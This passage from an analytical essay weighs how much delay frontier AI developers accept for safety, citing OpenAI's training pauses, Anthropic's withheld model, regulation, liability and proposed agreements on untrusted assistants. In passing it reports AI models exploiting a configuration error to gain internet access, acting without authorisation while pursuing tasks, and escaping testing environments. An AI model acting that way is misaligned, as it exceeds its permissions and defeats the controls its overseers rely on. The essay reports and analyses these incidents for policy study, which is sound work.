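*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Nine days after that report, OpenAI paused alone because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The dates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security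 incident*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI acknowledges in the November publication that its stricter requirements for evidence slow its releases.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

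OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days. That is longer than the delay from a lightly filtered model, from restricting only critical tasks, or from approving every experiment, but less than a quarter of 3.8 months. Both pauses followed security failures, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI will do after a bad incident than of what it would do to prevent one. OpenAI may also have lost less than usual by pausing, because it was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

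Anthropic has mostly delayed sales. It announced Mythos Preview in April but judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Customers waited about two months for Fable 5, a model of similar ability with safeguards, while Anthropic's staff could use the stronger models. In June the company argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic indicated it would not pause alone, because the "least cautious" developers could catch up.

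Some people who know these companies well doubt that they would give up much time for safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). These departures and Bengio's appeal are good evidence that insiders and experts disagree about the companies' willingness to slow down, but they don't show how many weeks a company would give up.

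### Who bears the cost

A developer's willingness to pay also depends on who loses by it.

| Who bears the cost | Example | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Fable 5 passed flagged requests to an older model | Lost sales, but the developer's own research continues |
| Capability teams | OpenAI paused training | The next model comes later |
| The safety team | A question-answering model for alignment research | None, unless the release waits for the safety work |

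Developers have most readily accepted measures that burden their customers, though customers can object. For example, Anthropic reversed its silent safeguard on Fable 5 within a day. In a race, a developer loses most when a measure burdens its capability teams, so OpenAI's pauses are the strongest evidence that a developer will accept some loss.

A restriction harms the company least when it falls on the safety team. Limiting that team to a question-answering model lowers the company's total research by only 2.4%, and the company loses no ground in the race if management keeps the release date fixed and leaves some of the safety work undone. A racing developer might therefore readily accept the restriction and use it badly. Before treating a restriction as a sign of caution, outsiders should ask whether the developer has committed to wait for the safety work.

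OpenAI made a better choice in August. When it had to move research into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work so that this work could resume first.

### Almost nothing, or a few weeks

There is a good argument that racing developers will accept almost no delay from using restricted assistants. The top companies are nearly tied, so each can expect to lose its position if it waits for months. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. One developer's carelessness could therefore lead a more careful developer to weaken its own requirements.

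Both companies also say that caution is difficult to sustain alone. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a slowdown by one developer could reduce overall safety if less cautious ones carry on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from OpenAI. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for a company to believe, since it justifies continuing.

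A developer in a race may accept some delay for the sake of safety. OpenAI stopped training twice and held back a finished model without any agreement from its competitors, and it said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. It could have kept training both times. Safety problems can also be commercially expensive, so a company may slow down out of self-interest.

On this evidence, a leading developer would probably accept a restriction that delays it by one to three weeks (the first three rows of the delay table), especially after an incident. It would probably refuse a delay of 3.8 months unless it had a long lead or something forced its rivals to wait too. This estimate is based mainly on one company over four months, and the acceptable delay could easily be shorter in a closer race or after a year without incidents.

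### Regulation and liability

Regulation can make a delay less of a competitive disadvantage by imposing it on everyone. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. If a safety team can finish its tests during those 30 days, an 8-day or 19-day delay does not postpone the release any further. This works for testing a finished model but not for research that changes how the company trains it.

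California and the EU already have rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI has published a framework that matches its practices to them. But rules about documents and risk assessments won't make a developer choose a safer assistant. A regulator would have to ask who or what produced the safety evidence, and whether the developer had reason to trust it.

Liability works differently, because it makes a company count harm to other people as its own cost. A company that cares only about money should accept a delay up to this length:

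longest acceptable delay = fall in the chance of an accident × damages the company would pay ÷ cost of a month's delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, and that each month of delay costs the company $500 million. If the company would pay for all the damage, it should accept a delay of up to one month. If it would pay for only a tenth, it should accept up to three days, but even the lightly filtered model would cause a longer delay than that.

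Courts are starting to test how much developers will have to pay. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments, and EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability will always give it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Agreements between rivals

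The companies disagree about who should decide. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants leading labs to be able to verify that their rivals have slowed down or stopped. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must set the rules. In a July report described in Axios' *First look* (2026), a group including Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, recommended a "verified slowdown" by the US and China.

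OpenAI has since moved closer to an agreement between companies. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would promise not to cross until they understand their models better and have better monitoring tools. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Neither proposal sets a threshold, so neither has yet caused a developer to wait.

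An agreement of this kind would remove the advantage of skipping safety work, but it could increase the pressure to use the full model. Suppose two tied companies reach a common limit, and each must complete the same safety work before going further. The work takes 12 months with the full model and 3.8 months longer with a question-answering model. The more cautious company would then lose the race because its safety research was slower.

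To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover the assistants as well as the evidence. It could list tasks where nobody may rely on an untrusted model, such as scoring the tests a developer must pass to continue. Pachocki also wants labs to check each other's safety claims. If those checks were strict enough that work by an untrusted full model took 3.8 months longer to pass, the two companies would finish together, and the cautious one would lose nothing by using the restricted assistant.
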